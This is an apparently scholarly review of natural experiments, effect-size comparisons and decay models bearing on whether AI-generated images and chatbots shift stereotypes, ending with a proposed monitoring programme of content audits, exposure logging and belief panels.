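Italy's switch from analogue to digital television replaced some of what people already watched, which is closer to the way AI images replace photographs than the arrival of television in Brazil and India. Regions switched one after another between November 2008 and June 2012, and the number of free national channels rose from about seven to more than fifty within days. *News Media and Crime Perceptions* (Mastrorocco and Minale, 2018) uses the switch to study concern about crime. Six channels had dominated Italian television, and their news programmes carried about twice as many crime stories as those of the main independent channel. In each region, the switch cut the six channels' share of viewing by about 8 percentage points. Almost all of that audience went to channels with no news, so the study measures the effect of replacing crime news mostly with entertainment.

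A national survey asked people each spring to name up to three priority problems for the country, and 57% named crime. The switch had no statistically significant effect on this share across the whole population. The share fell by 4.6 percentage points among people aged 50 to 65 and by 5.2 points among those over 65. Older people watched more television and used other sources less, so a larger effect on them makes sense. However, the main result comes from a subgroup, and it would be more convincing if the economists had predicted it in advance.

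The effect also seemed to grow. In the whole population it was near zero in the first five months, about 2 points after six to twelve months, and 4 points after more than a year. Cumulative exposure should produce this pattern, but the evidence that the effect grew is weak. The analysis ends with the spring 2010 survey, when only Sardinia, which switched first in November 2008, and at most a few other regions had had digital television for more than a year. The 4-point figure may therefore partly reflect something particular to Sardinia.

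Other checks support the main finding. Regions showed no change before they switched, and neither crime rates nor the number of crime stories on the channels owned by Silvio Berlusconi, then prime minister, changed in step with the switch. Survey respondents could name only three problems, so growing worry about jobs during a recession could have pushed crime off their lists, but Mastrorocco and Minale controlled for regional unemployment. The fault in staggered comparisons should have had little effect here, because most regions had not yet switched by the last survey.

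### The Merseyside boycott

The newspaper case resembles slow drift more closely than the television studies do, because readers were exposed to a topic they had not sought out. On 15 April 1989, a crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool supporters. *The Sun*, Britain's most popular tabloid, falsely blamed the supporters and accused them of robbing the dead. People across Merseyside, the county around Liverpool, stopped buying it, and many still refuse to. *The Sun* was also the most widely read newspaper hostile to the European Union, and many of its readers bought it for sport and celebrity news. Foos and Bischof (2022), in *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion*, reasoned that the boycott had kept years of anti-EU coverage from former readers for reasons unrelated to the EU.

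In a 2021 telephone survey, 62% of newsagents in Merseyside said they did not sell the newspaper, compared with about one in ten in neighbouring Lancashire and Cheshire. The study compared attitudes in Merseyside and the rest of northern England using a yearly national survey from 1983 to 2004, which covers 15 years of the boycott. Attitudes to the EU became more favourable in Merseyside than elsewhere. UnHerd (2019) reports that an early version of the study put the fall in Euroscepticism at between 8 and 15 percentage points. Press Gazette quotes a central estimate of about 11.

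An 11-point effect seems too large to come from lost readers alone. Sales in Merseyside fell from about 55,000 copies a day to 12,000, by an estimate that nobody has been able to verify. If three people read each copy, the paper lost about 130,000 readers, or roughly 12% of the county's adults, and nearly all of them would have had to stop opposing the EU to produce an effect that large. The true effect may be smaller, or the sales estimate may be too low. Former readers may also have influenced friends and family who never read the paper, and young people may never have started reading it. The change was largest among working-class voters, who had been the most likely readers, and among people who came of age during the boycott.

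Because the boycott affected only one region, any other change confined to Merseyside in those years would also count as an effect of the boycott. One candidate is the EU development money that began to reach the county on a large scale in 1994. Those grants might also have mattered most to working-class people, so the pattern across groups does not rule them out. The estimate also includes the effect of whatever people read instead of *The Sun*.

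### A show that reached everyone at once

In each of these cases, the media reached some places much later than others, or never. When a programme airs nationally on one date, researchers have to rely on differences in how much people watch. The dispute over the American reality series *16 and Pregnant* shows how easily that can go wrong.

MTV first broadcast the series, which followed pregnant teenagers, in June 2009. The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine reasoned that young people would see more of it in areas where they had watched a lot of MTV before it began, so they compared changes in teenage births between areas with high and low MTV viewing. In a 2015 article, they estimated that the series had reduced teenage births by about 4% within 18 months, roughly a quarter of the national decline over that period. They also found that searches and tweets about birth control and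 abortion rose when episodes aired.

Earlier MTV viewing is a sound measure of exposure only if teenage births in high-MTV and low-MTV areas would otherwise have followed parallel trends. David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner challenged this assumption because the areas differed in ethnic mix and unemployment, which could affect both what teenagers watched and how fast births were falling. When they allowed birth trends to differ with either characteristic, the estimated effect disappeared. They also extended the data backwards and ran placebo tests, which found an "effect" long before the TV series existed.

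Kearney and Levine replied that the critics had reproduced every result in their article. They saw no sign of diverging trends in their study period, 2005 to 2010, and argued that a false result in one earlier period did not rule out a real break in 2009. That is true, but I think the critics have the better argument. A recession was under way, so it is reasonable to let areas with different unemployment rates follow different trends, and a causal estimate should hold up when this is done. Their criticism does not show that the series had no effect. The evidence from searches and tweets is stronger because it uses the timing of individual episodes, but it measures only viewers' interest.

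### Which events get studied

Television networks have expanded in dozens of countries, and thousands of newspapers have opened and closed. Researchers write up a small and unrepresentative share of these events. Suppose 40 teams each study a different event, the true effect is always 1 point, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points. About four teams would get a significant result in the expected direction, and their estimates would average 3.6 points. If only those four teams published, readers would conclude that the effect was almost four times its true size.

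Researchers also choose events in which the media changed drastically, because effects are easiest to detect there. Brazilian soap operas showed childless heroines in a country of large families, and cable television showed city life to Indian villagers. Replacing a photograph of a male programmer with an AI picture of one changes what people see far less, so the effects in these studies are probably near the upper limit of what to expect from synthetic media.

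### New chatbot versions as a natural experiment

Qiu and colleagues proposed that chatbots and their users might lock each other into the same beliefs, and they tested part of this idea using the releases of new model versions. They reasoned that each new version has learned from more recent human text, so if the loop exists, users' ideas should narrow faster after a new version replaces the old one.

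They used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's GPT models through a third-party website over roughly a year. They removed some 98,000 that looked like automated use. From the rest, they extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broad themes near the trunk. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. For two concepts picked at random, the researchers found the smallest branch that contained both, and scored diversity as

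diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size / branch size) / log(tree size)

If the tree has a million concepts and every pair sits within a branch of a thousand concepts, the score is 0.5. It is 1 when the concepts are unrelated and 0 when they are all the same.

The researchers then looked for a bend in the diversity trend on the date the website switched to a new version. Most confounders change gradually, so a sudden bend is some evidence that the switch caused it. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches they had data for. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, though, only two of six measures showed a significant downward turn, and one pointed upwards. Over the whole period, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. A separate analysis compared each of the most active 1% of users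 with themselves. Diversity dropped after new versions on all six measures, but only two of the drops were significant.

Several things besides a feedback loop could explain the result. Users may have moved some kinds of question from one model to the other, which could make one set of conversations narrower without changing anyone's ideas. The GPT-4 data also have an unexplained four-month gap. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides the human text in its training data. If it gave shorter answers or declined more political questions, users might raise fewer topics in reply, even without a feedback loop.

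Everyone on the website switched on the same day, so there was no comparison group. But the site usually changed versions some time after OpenAI's public release, so publicity about the release probably did not cause the bends. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and do not know why the drops occurred.

### Predicting who will be exposed

Chatbots also spread outside such websites, and researchers can compare people according to how likely they were to use one. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, analysed the browsing records of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They calculated the share of each household's 2021 browsing time spent on websites offering things a chatbot could do. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so using it cannot have affected this score. Households with a score one standard deviation higher were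 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024.

The economists used the score as an instrument, meaning something that changes whether people adopt a technology but affects the outcome in no other way:

effect of adoption = difference in outcome per unit of score / difference in adoption per unit of score

By one estimate, adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing by about 150 log points, multiplying it by roughly four and a half, without changing the time people spent on productive tasks.

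This is a useful template because researchers can calculate the score from behaviour that came before the technology, even for people who never adopt it. But the estimate is fragile because the difference in adoption is small, and dividing by 0.025 multiplies every difference by 40. If households with higher scores would have increased their leisure browsing by 1% more than others for some unrelated reason, the estimate would be too high by about 40 log points, or nearly 50%. The design also relies on the same kind of assumption as the MTV study, because it uses earlier habits to stand in for exposure to something that arrived everywhere at once. Students and job seekers, for example, probably had high scores in 2021, and their lives were changing for many other reasons.

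Effects on beliefs would be even harder to detect. Suppose using a chatbot raises someone's guess about the share of male developers by 2 percentage points. Households one standard deviation apart on the score would then differ by 0.05 points on average. If guesses had a standard deviation of 10 points, researchers would need about 310,000 respondents for a good chance of detecting that difference. A score based on how many AI images people were likely to see would work better if it predicted exposure more strongly. The browsing data also leave out phones, where people look at most of their pictures and videos.

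Another version of this approach compares settings instead of people. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used records of 138,386 students from 2016 to 2025 to compare courses that relied on take-home work, which a chatbot can do, with courses that relied on supervised exams. If students were using AI to do their work, grades should have risen more in the take-home courses after November 2022. The estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero if the pandemic's influence on grades was assumed to have passed by then, and small but positive if it was assumed to have persisted. The researchers could rule out an average effect above 0.11 points on a four-point scale.

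Studies of AI images would also benefit from reporting results under both assumptions, because the long decline in several American biases also stalled or reversed in 2020 and 2021, shortly before AI images spread. Institutions adapt too. In the university study, instructors had been moving away from take-home work since before ChatGPT, which would hide some of its effect. Picture editors could similarly change what readers see if they notice that generated engineers are all men.

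### Events that could serve for AI

Italy's national block of ChatGPT, which looks like the cleanest natural experiment available, was far too short to measure slow changes in belief. The country's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for about four weeks in April 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting round the block increased. Even if AI had been shifting a stereotype at the fastest rate on record, about 0.02 standard deviations a year, and the block had stopped this completely, researchers would have needed between six and seven million people in each group to detect the effect. Countries where ChatGPT has been unavailable for longer, such as China, have chatbots of their own.

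Staggered launches give researchers longer to compare people who have a feature with people who don't. Google added AI summaries to its search results in the United States in May 2024 and in Germany, Spain and Italy in March 2025, and the delay had little to do with stereotypes in those countries. But ten months is a short time for beliefs to change, and American and German beliefs might have changed differently even without the summaries. Random launches within one country would be much better. Technology companies often give a new feature to a random share of users first, and they would have a randomized experiment if they surveyed those users and everyone else about their beliefs. Few companies have a reason to do this or to publish the results.

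An update that changes what a generator shows could be more informative than a launch. In Gupta and Brown's tests, the share of men in Stable Diffusion's pictures of workers fell from 81% to 70% between its two latest versions. When a company makes a change like this in a service it runs itself, all its users get the new pictures at once, and users of rival services can form the comparison group. Users would not have chosen the new mix of pictures, although they would still have chosen the service. Researchers would need a record of both groups' beliefs from before the update, but companies rarely announce such changes in advance.

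The closure of Sora is a weaker natural experiment than it seems. Coignion and colleagues counted videos in its public feed shortly before OpenAI shut the service, and their count implies about 22 million public videos a year. That is less than 0.4% of the roughly 6.2 billion produced each year by the six other providers that publish figures. Sora's users could also move to a competitor the next day, and videos already copied to other platforms stayed there. The closure could change the exposure of people who had spent hours a day in Sora's own feed, but they had chosen to do so and probably differ from everyone else.

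The EU's labelling duty has applied since August 2026 in some countries and not in others, which gives a difference-in-differences study the two groups it needs. But the duty changes what people know about a picture, not the picture itself, and AlDahoul and colleagues found that labelling AI faces did not change their effect on stereotypes. The difference in labelling between countries may also be small, because platforms miss many AI posts and some companies may label content outside Europe too, to follow one rule everywhere. Researchers could use the duty to test whether labels protect people from stereotypes, but they would learn little about the effects of the pictures themselves.

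### Why an unexposed group is hard to find

Globo took more than twenty years to cover most of Brazil, whereas ChatGPT opened to most of the world on a single day in November 2022. Image generators were also released widely all at once. The older studies relied on transmitters that reached some places and not others, but AI content has almost no such limits.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters brings back the problem that people choose whether to adopt. Blank and colleagues found that younger and richer households took up ChatGPT faster, and that the gap was widening. In the American attitude data, bias also rose most among young people after 2021. A difference-in-differences estimate comparing the two groups could therefore reflect a change already under way among the young rather than an effect of AI.

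The hardest obstacle is spillover, in which exposure also affects the comparison group. Non-users see AI pictures in news articles and talk to people who use AI. A difference-in-differences estimate therefore misses any effect the two groups share, as does a comparison of heavy and light viewers.

The Italian data contain hints of such spillover. Among older people who never watched television, concern about crime barely fell on one measure. On another, it fell a little under half as much as among viewers, though that difference from zero could be due to chance. Younger people's concern fell only after more than a year, and Mastrorocco and Minale suspect that the decline spread to them from older people. Spillover caused limited error in the television and newspaper studies, because they compared whole regions and most conversation takes place within a region. The estimates for Globo and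 Merseyside include the effect of neighbours on one another, which is part of what researchers want to measure.

To get the same benefit for AI, researchers would have to compare whole communities that differ in exposure and have little contact with each other. Language may be the best remaining boundary between such communities. People mostly read and talk within their own language, and in Visokay and colleagues' data, AI text was nearly twice as common on English-only web pages as on pages with no English. Images need no translation, however, so the comparison would work better for written profiles of workers than for pictures of them. Countries with different languages also have different histories of women's employment, and their stereotypes may not have followed parallel trends even before AI-generated media appeared.

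## Comparing effect sizes: do small effects add up?

The main results on media and belief come as correlations, percentage points, birth rates and scores on timed tests. Converting them all to the standardised difference, d, puts them on one scale. For a correlation, the conversion is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

The r of 0.107 from the largest cultivation meta-analysis converts to a d of 0.214 / 0.994, or about 0.22. This is the expected difference in belief between a person whose viewing is one standard deviation above average and a person one below, divided by the standard deviation of beliefs among people who watch the same amount. For a yes-or-no answer, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who say yes. In Italy, 57% of people named crime as a priority problem, so the standard deviation is 0.495 and a fall of 4.6 points is a d of about 0.09.

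The table includes one trial not described earlier, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of them used a version that slipped in arguments against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered an opening. Others used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

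A positive d means that people moved towards what the content showed or argued.

| Study | What the researchers compared | d |
|---|---|---|
| Television meta-analysis (2021) | People who watch more and people who watch less | 0.22 |
| Hermann and colleagues | The same for social media | 0.25 |
| Sim and colleagues, first experiment | Minutes of fully stereotyped AI pictures, or pictures of objects | −0.05 |
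| Sim and colleagues, three experiments | Minutes of counter-stereotypic AI pictures, or pictures of objects | 0.11 |
| Glickman and Sharot | 300 AI pictures of financial managers, or abstract patterns | 0.46 |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation, or an unrelated one | 0.36 |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks with the covertly persuasive chatbot, or the ordinary one | 0.03 |
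| Mastrorocco and Minale, ages 50 to 65 | Up to about 18 months with less crime news, or the usual amount | 0.09 |
| La Ferrara and colleagues | Years of access to Globo, or none (chance of a birth in a given year) | 0.02 |
| Foos and Bischof | Up to 15 years of a newspaper boycott, or none | at least 0.22 |

The largest value comes from two and a half minutes of pictures and one of the smallest from years of television, which is a good reason not to rank the rows by size. Glickman and Sharot asked people about the same job they had seen pictured seconds earlier. La Ferrara and colleagues compared births across whole areas, so their figure includes women who rarely watched. It also depends on whether the effect is measured per year or over a lifetime. The yearly difference added up to about 0.2 children over a lifetime. If the number of children has a standard deviation of 2.5, that is a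 d of 0.08, four times the yearly figure.

The comparison groups differ too. One control group saw abstract patterns, which contain no managers, whereas Italian viewers replaced crime news with entertainment. The standard deviation also changes from row to row. A two-point rise in people's guesses of the share of developers who are men is a d of 0.2 if the standard deviation of the guesses is 10 points, but 0.1 if it is 20.

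### Errors that shrink and errors that inflate

Random error in measuring a belief widens the spread of answers, so it shrinks d. On a test with a reliability of 0.5, such as the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a true d of 0.10 shows up as about 0.07.

Confounding and selective publication, by contrast, usually make effects look larger than they are. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science*, point out that in large enough data sets nearly all psychological variables correlate slightly with one another. Some researchers estimate these background correlations at up to r = 0.10 in some fields, which is nearly as large as the cultivation estimate. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, cite a project that repeated experiments published in prestigious journals. Even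 when the original finding held up, the new effect was about half as large.

Correcting for only one of these errors can make an estimate worse. Suppose viewing causes a correlation of 0.03 and confounding adds 0.077. If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the standard correction for measurement error doubles both parts, giving a total of 0.214, or a d of 0.44. Less than a third of that is the effect of viewing.

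### The dispute over small effects

The case for taking small effects seriously often starts with baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculated how much of the variation in a single at-bat, one player's turn to hit, comes from differences in skill between professional players. Their batting averages, the share of turns that produce a hit, centre on about 0.270 with a standard deviation of 0.025. The share due to skill is then

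0.025² / (0.270 × 0.730) ≈ 0.003

or about a third of 1%. When Abelson asked staff and graduate students in Yale's psychology department to estimate it, the median of 61 answers was 25%.

Skill matters far more over a season. In 550 turns at bat, a .320 hitter gets 176 hits and a .220 hitter gets 121. By the same method, skill accounts for about 64% of the variation in players' season averages, because luck largely cancels out. Abelson concluded that a tiny effect in one study can badly understate the influence of a factor that operates repeatedly, and named the persuasive effects of advertising as a possible example.

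Funder and Ozer extended the argument to psychology in general. They think an r of 0.05 is very small for a single event but potentially consequential over many, and an r of 0.10 potentially more consequential. They put the effect of antihistamines on a runny nose at r = 0.11, close to the cultivation estimate. They also object to the common practice of squaring r, which can make a correlation look negligible. In a game that pays 5 cents if a nickel lands heads and 10 cents if a dime does, the nickel's correlation with the payout is 0.45 and the dime's is 0.89. The squares are 20% and 80%, which suggests that the dime matters four times as much, although it is worth only twice as much.

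*Small Effects* (Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow, 2022) argues more generally that complex behaviour, like many inherited traits, probably has a great many causes, each with a small effect. Psychologists should therefore expect small effects and stop rewarding large ones, which are often inflated. Small effects can also have real consequences when they build up over time or reach many people.

Primbs and colleagues replied that such a claim needs evidence. Götz and colleagues had cited research on the IAT as an example of accumulation, but according to Primbs and colleagues, IAT researchers have neither demonstrated it nor specified how it would happen. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues (2023), in *Not all effects are indispensable*, checked how other researchers used the argument. Of the 48 articles that had cited Götz and colleagues by February 2022, 31 did so to justify an effect's importance,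 and none considered any reason the effect might not matter.

Anvari and colleagues want anyone who claims that an effect accumulates to name the processes that would strengthen it and those that would weaken it, so that others can test the claim. Habituation weakens effects because people respond less each time they encounter the same thing. Homeostasis also weakens them because a system returns to a set point after a disturbance, as people's happiness often does after a life change.

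For belief drift, Anvari and colleagues have the stronger position, because the baseball analogy assumes that effects last, which is the point in doubt. A hit counts for the whole season, but a belief shifted by a picture may return to where it started within a month. Funder and Ozer acknowledge that some effects level off, stop or reverse, and Abelson's conclusion applied only where the potential for accumulation was substantial. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who has to show that an effect lasts, and researchers can measure whether it does.

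### A model of accumulation and decay

The simplest model has two quantities. Each week, exposure pushes the average belief by a fixed amount, and a fixed share of the existing shift fades:

next week's shift = (1 − decay rate) × this week's shift + weekly push

The shift stops growing when the amount that fades each week equals the weekly push, so its maximum is the push divided by the decay rate. For a push of 0.01 standard deviations a week, the model gives these results.

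| Weekly decay | Shift after 4 weeks | After 1 year | After 5 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.52 | 2.6 | none |
| 1% | 0.039 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.034 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.019 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The effects in the first and third rows differ by a factor of 26 after five years, but by only 0.006 standard deviations after four weeks, which no affordable trial could detect. A month-long study that finds a push of 0.01 standard deviations a week is therefore consistent with either a very large long-term change in a society's beliefs or almost none. The two cases differ only in how quickly the effect decays, which short studies rarely measure.

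The first row can't be right for a push of this size. It implies a shift of 0.52 standard deviations a year, when the fastest stereotype trends on record moved by 0.02 to 0.03 a year from all causes together. Either the weekly push from ordinary media is far below 0.01 or most of it fades. Every figure in the table scales with the push, so at 0.001 a week each would be a tenth as large.

### How fast effects fade

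Political scientists have measured how quickly effects fade more often than stereotype researchers have. In a randomised experiment during Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, described by Washington Monthly, television advertising raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 percentage points per 1,000 rating points, or roughly ten viewings per person. A week later the effect was −0.17 percentage points, effectively zero. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, also found that most of the effect of campaign advertising faded quickly, but some of it lasted at least six weeks in the 2000 presidential race. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), the effect of a short partisan article or video clip could last up to a week.

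The effects of conversations with AI last longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42% of the change in British adults' political views remained after a month. The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers questioned 2,782 people again after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

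Velez and colleagues measured how their chatbot's effect faded in a pilot for their main trial. For nine days, the chatbot told half of 4,423 participants about the benefits of social media for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account whenever the subject came up. The difference between the groups was 0.17 standard deviations during the pilot, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks. The effect on one belief lasted longer than the others, as people in the first group were still less likely after eight weeks to think that scientists agree social media is harmful.

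Since these studies waited for different lengths of time, it helps to convert each result to a weekly rate:

weekly decay = 1 − (share remaining)^(1 / weeks)

| Study | Time since exposure | Share remaining | Implied weekly decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry's television advertising | 1 week | none | about 100% |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | 3 weeks | 58% | 16% |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | 9 weeks | 16% | 19% |
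| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | 1 month | 36–42% | 18–21% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | about 10 months | 14% | 4% |

The last row does not fit a constant rate of decay. If an effect faded by 20% a week for ten months, less than 0.01% of it would remain, far below 14%. The people and topics differed between studies, but the most likely explanation is that much of an effect fades within weeks and a smaller part lasts.

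That smaller, lasting part could dominate in the long run. Suppose that 14% of each weekly push of 0.01 never fades and the rest fades by 20% a week. The fading part levels off at 0.043, while the lasting part grows by 0.0014 a week and reaches 0.36 after five years, for a total of about 0.4. If the whole push faded by 20% a week, the total would level off at 0.05. The interval around the measured 14% runs from about 3 to 26%, which would put the five-year total anywhere between 0.13 and 0.71. The measured share may also still be shrinking. Researchers cannot distinguish a lasting effect from slow fading with a follow-up after one month, so the most useful measurements are the later ones they usually skip. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after their main trial but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

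Some experiments report no decay, but their samples are too small to rule it out. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the gain was as large after two weeks as at the start. With 400 participants, though, the margin of error allows for a loss of nearly half the gain in that time, or about 28% a week. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), chatbots argued for either duty-based or outcome-based ethics. After two weeks, the shift towards duty had partly faded. The shift towards outcomes had not changed significantly, but that group had only about 64 people.

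Part of the early drop may come from people first answering as they think the researchers want and stopping once that pressure has gone, rather than from forgetting. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes this possibility. That part of the initial effect was never a change in belief, so including it makes real changes in belief look shorter-lived than they are.

The main trial by Velez and colleagues is a rare attempt to observe accumulation directly. If each week added 0.01, the model would give an effect of 0.08 after eight weeks without decay, above the top of their interval (0.069), and 0.057 with 10% weekly decay, inside the interval. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth, but their margins of error were too wide to rule it out. The dose was also small and came late. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten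 participants in the covert group never saw it do so. The effect was 0.10 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, compared with 0.06 for an opening within the past week. That looks like rapid fading, but those groups were not randomly assigned.

All of these measurements concern arguments, and nearly all concern politics. For pictures, the best evidence is still the three-day follow-up by Guilbeault and colleagues. Nobody has measured how fast the effect of seeing many AI-generated images of engineers in a feed fades.

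### What the simple model leaves out

**Saturation.** If people move towards what they see, the weekly push weakens as the remaining gap shrinks. Suppose people guess that 80% of developers are men, generated pictures show 98%, and each week closes 0.1% of the gap. Without decay, the average guess rises by 4.1 points in five years, rather than the 4.7 that a constant push would give, and it can never rise by more than 18. With 1% weekly decay, it settles 1.6 points up, compared with 1.8 for a constant push. So saturation matters mostly when decay is slow. People may also stop noticing extra exposure. In a classic experiment that Anvari and colleagues cite, passers-by were more likely to look up at an empty sky when a group was already looking up, but adding people beyond five made little difference.

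Counter-messages, such as female colleagues, news stories and the mostly female developers Gemini depicts, push the other way. If they cancel 0.004 of a weekly push of 0.01, the ceiling falls by 40%. People can also resist. Participants in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased than users of the ordinary version did, and were less inclined to keep using it.

Conversation can slow the fading of a shift in beliefs. If friends and colleagues pass on 5% of the average shift each week while 10% fades, the net decay is 5% and the ceiling doubles. If they pass on 9%, the ceiling is ten times higher. Anvari and colleagues cite an experiment on 61 million Facebook users in which messages about voting affected both the recipients and their close friends. But conversation also exposes people to opposing views, so one person's shift may disappear faster among friends who never saw the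 pictures.

AI models learn from text and pictures that earlier models helped to produce, so bias can feed back through the training data. Glickman and Sharot's model, trained on people's inconsistent answers, turned a 3-point bias into a 15-point one. When they trained it instead on correct answers, with 3% switched to create the same average bias, it just reproduced the 3-point bias. The strength of the feedback therefore depends on how inconsistent the training data are. The experiment covered only one cycle, from people to a model to new people.

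If each new generation of models adds a further shift in people's beliefs equal to a share g of the previous one, the total after many generations is the first shift divided by (1 − g). A g of 0.2 makes the total a quarter larger than the first shift, and a g of 0.5 makes it twice as large. No study has measured g for stereotypes, and Google's work on Gemini suggests that developers can change it.

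### Small shifts at the extremes

A shift in the average belief that hardly matters for a typical person can noticeably increase the number of people with extreme beliefs. Suppose that the strength of employers' belief that women are unsuited to software work follows a bell curve, and that employers at least two standard deviations above the average refuse to interview women. That is 2.28% of employers, or 22,800 in a million. If the whole curve moves up by 0.1 standard deviations, the cutoff is 1.9 standard deviations above the new average, and 2.87% of employers are beyond it. That is 5,900 more employers per million, an increase of 26%. With a cutoff at three standard deviations, the increase would be 38%, though from a much smaller base.

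This assumes the curve keeps its shape, which saturation makes doubtful, because people who already hold a strong stereotype have the least room to move. The spread matters as much as the average. If beliefs become more alike as the average shifts, and the standard deviation shrinks by 5%, the line is 1.9 / 0.95 = 2 standard deviations from the new average, and the share beyond it is 2.28% again. If the average stays the same and the standard deviation grows by 5%, about 2.8% are beyond the line.

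Detecting a change by counting extreme answers takes far more respondents than detecting it by measuring the average. Two surveys of about 1,600 people each have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the mean. Each survey would need about 11,000 people to detect the resulting rise in extreme answers from 2.28% to 2.87%.

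## A monitoring programme: what it would have to contain

How far a belief drifts depends on how much skewed content people see, how much each week of exposure shifts the belief, and how quickly that shift fades. Nobody has measured all of this for any stereotype. Researchers can't work it out by combining separate studies, because an audit of American image generators doesn't show what the British adults in a survey saw. A monitoring programme would have to record content, exposure and beliefs in one country over the same years. It would also have to randomise part of the exposure so that researchers could tell an effect of AI content from a coincidence.

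### A quarterly content index

Every three months, auditors would run the same prompts on the leading image, video and text generators and publish the share of each social group in the results. Samples would have to be larger than in most one-off audits. Gupta and Brown generated 100 images per occupation for each version of Stable Diffusion. With 100 images, a generator that shows men 80% of the time could easily produce a sample with 72% or 88% men, so the quarterly figures would vary even if the generator never changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80 to 85%, auditors would need about 900 images per occupation from each model. For ten models and 20 occupations, that is 180,000 images a quarter, which would cost €7,200 at four cents each.

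Using the same prompts each quarter makes the results comparable. But a developer could tune a model to look balanced on a published list, so auditors should keep part of the list secret. They also need prompts in the country's own language. The usual German word for programmer, *Programmierer*, is grammatically masculine, so some German prompts should describe the work without naming the job. The auditors would code stock photos and image search results in the same way, because the change in people's exposure depends on what the AI pictures replaced.

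An index that counts every model equally can differ greatly from what people see. Suppose one model supplies 70% of the AI pictures in circulation and 98% of its pictures show men, while another supplies the rest and 50% of its pictures show men. The plain average is 74% men, but 83.6% of the AI pictures in circulation show men. Usage surveys can provide rough weights, and samples from real feeds would then show whether the weighted index matches what people see.

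### Logging what people see

Those samples would come from people who let researchers log their viewing. The closest working model is Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*. Pew started with 1,254 people who had answered a pilot survey in November 2023 and already had the polling company Ipsos's tracking app. By March 2025, 1,102 still belonged to the tracking panel, 992 agreed to let Ipsos share their individual records, and 900 were active that month. The study therefore lost 28% of its starting group in 16 months, although everyone in it had already accepted tracking. At that rate, a programme that wanted 2,000 people logging after 16 months would have to start with about 2,800 and keep recruiting.

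Pew's team then fetched the text of the pages a few days after the month ended. It succeeded for 87% of the 1.1 million different addresses, but its software could not collect images, audio, video or anything behind a login, which is most of what a study of stereotypes in pictures needs. The logging software would have to capture pictures as they appear on screen, which is much easier in a web browser than in a phone app. For apps, members can ask the platform for their own viewing history, which EU law entitles them to, and donate it.

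Researchers could not rely on platforms to identify the synthetic items. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms labelled only a third of deepfakes and commonly stripped the machine-readable marks of AI origin from uploaded files. Even a researcher who has the file may therefore find no trace of where it came from. The programme would need its own detectors, corrected for their error rates, and human coders to check them.

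The coders could see only a small sample of what members watch. If 2,000 members each watched 332 short videos a day, the rate among TikTok users who donated their histories, they would watch about 240 million a year. Taking 50 items per member from one random week in each quarter would give 400,000 items a year, which software could sort by whether they show people at work.

### A belief panel with fresh samples

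Everyone in the exposure sample would also belong to a larger panel that answers the same belief questions every year. The survey organisation would draw panel members at random from home addresses or a population register. Each year it would also survey 3,000 newly drawn people, once each. A decade of yearly questions might change how panel members guess, and comparing them with the newcomers would probably reveal any resulting gap larger than about 0.6 percentage points. Interviewers would question about 2,000 panel members in person each year to guard against AI-completed responses and to measure how much answers differ between a website and a face-to-face interview.

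For each stereotype, the panel needs at least one factual estimate, one statement to agree or disagree with, and one question about feelings, such as how comfortable someone would be with a woman leading a software team. Factual questions alone are not enough, because in Jamieson and Romer's television study, fear changed while beliefs about local crime did not.

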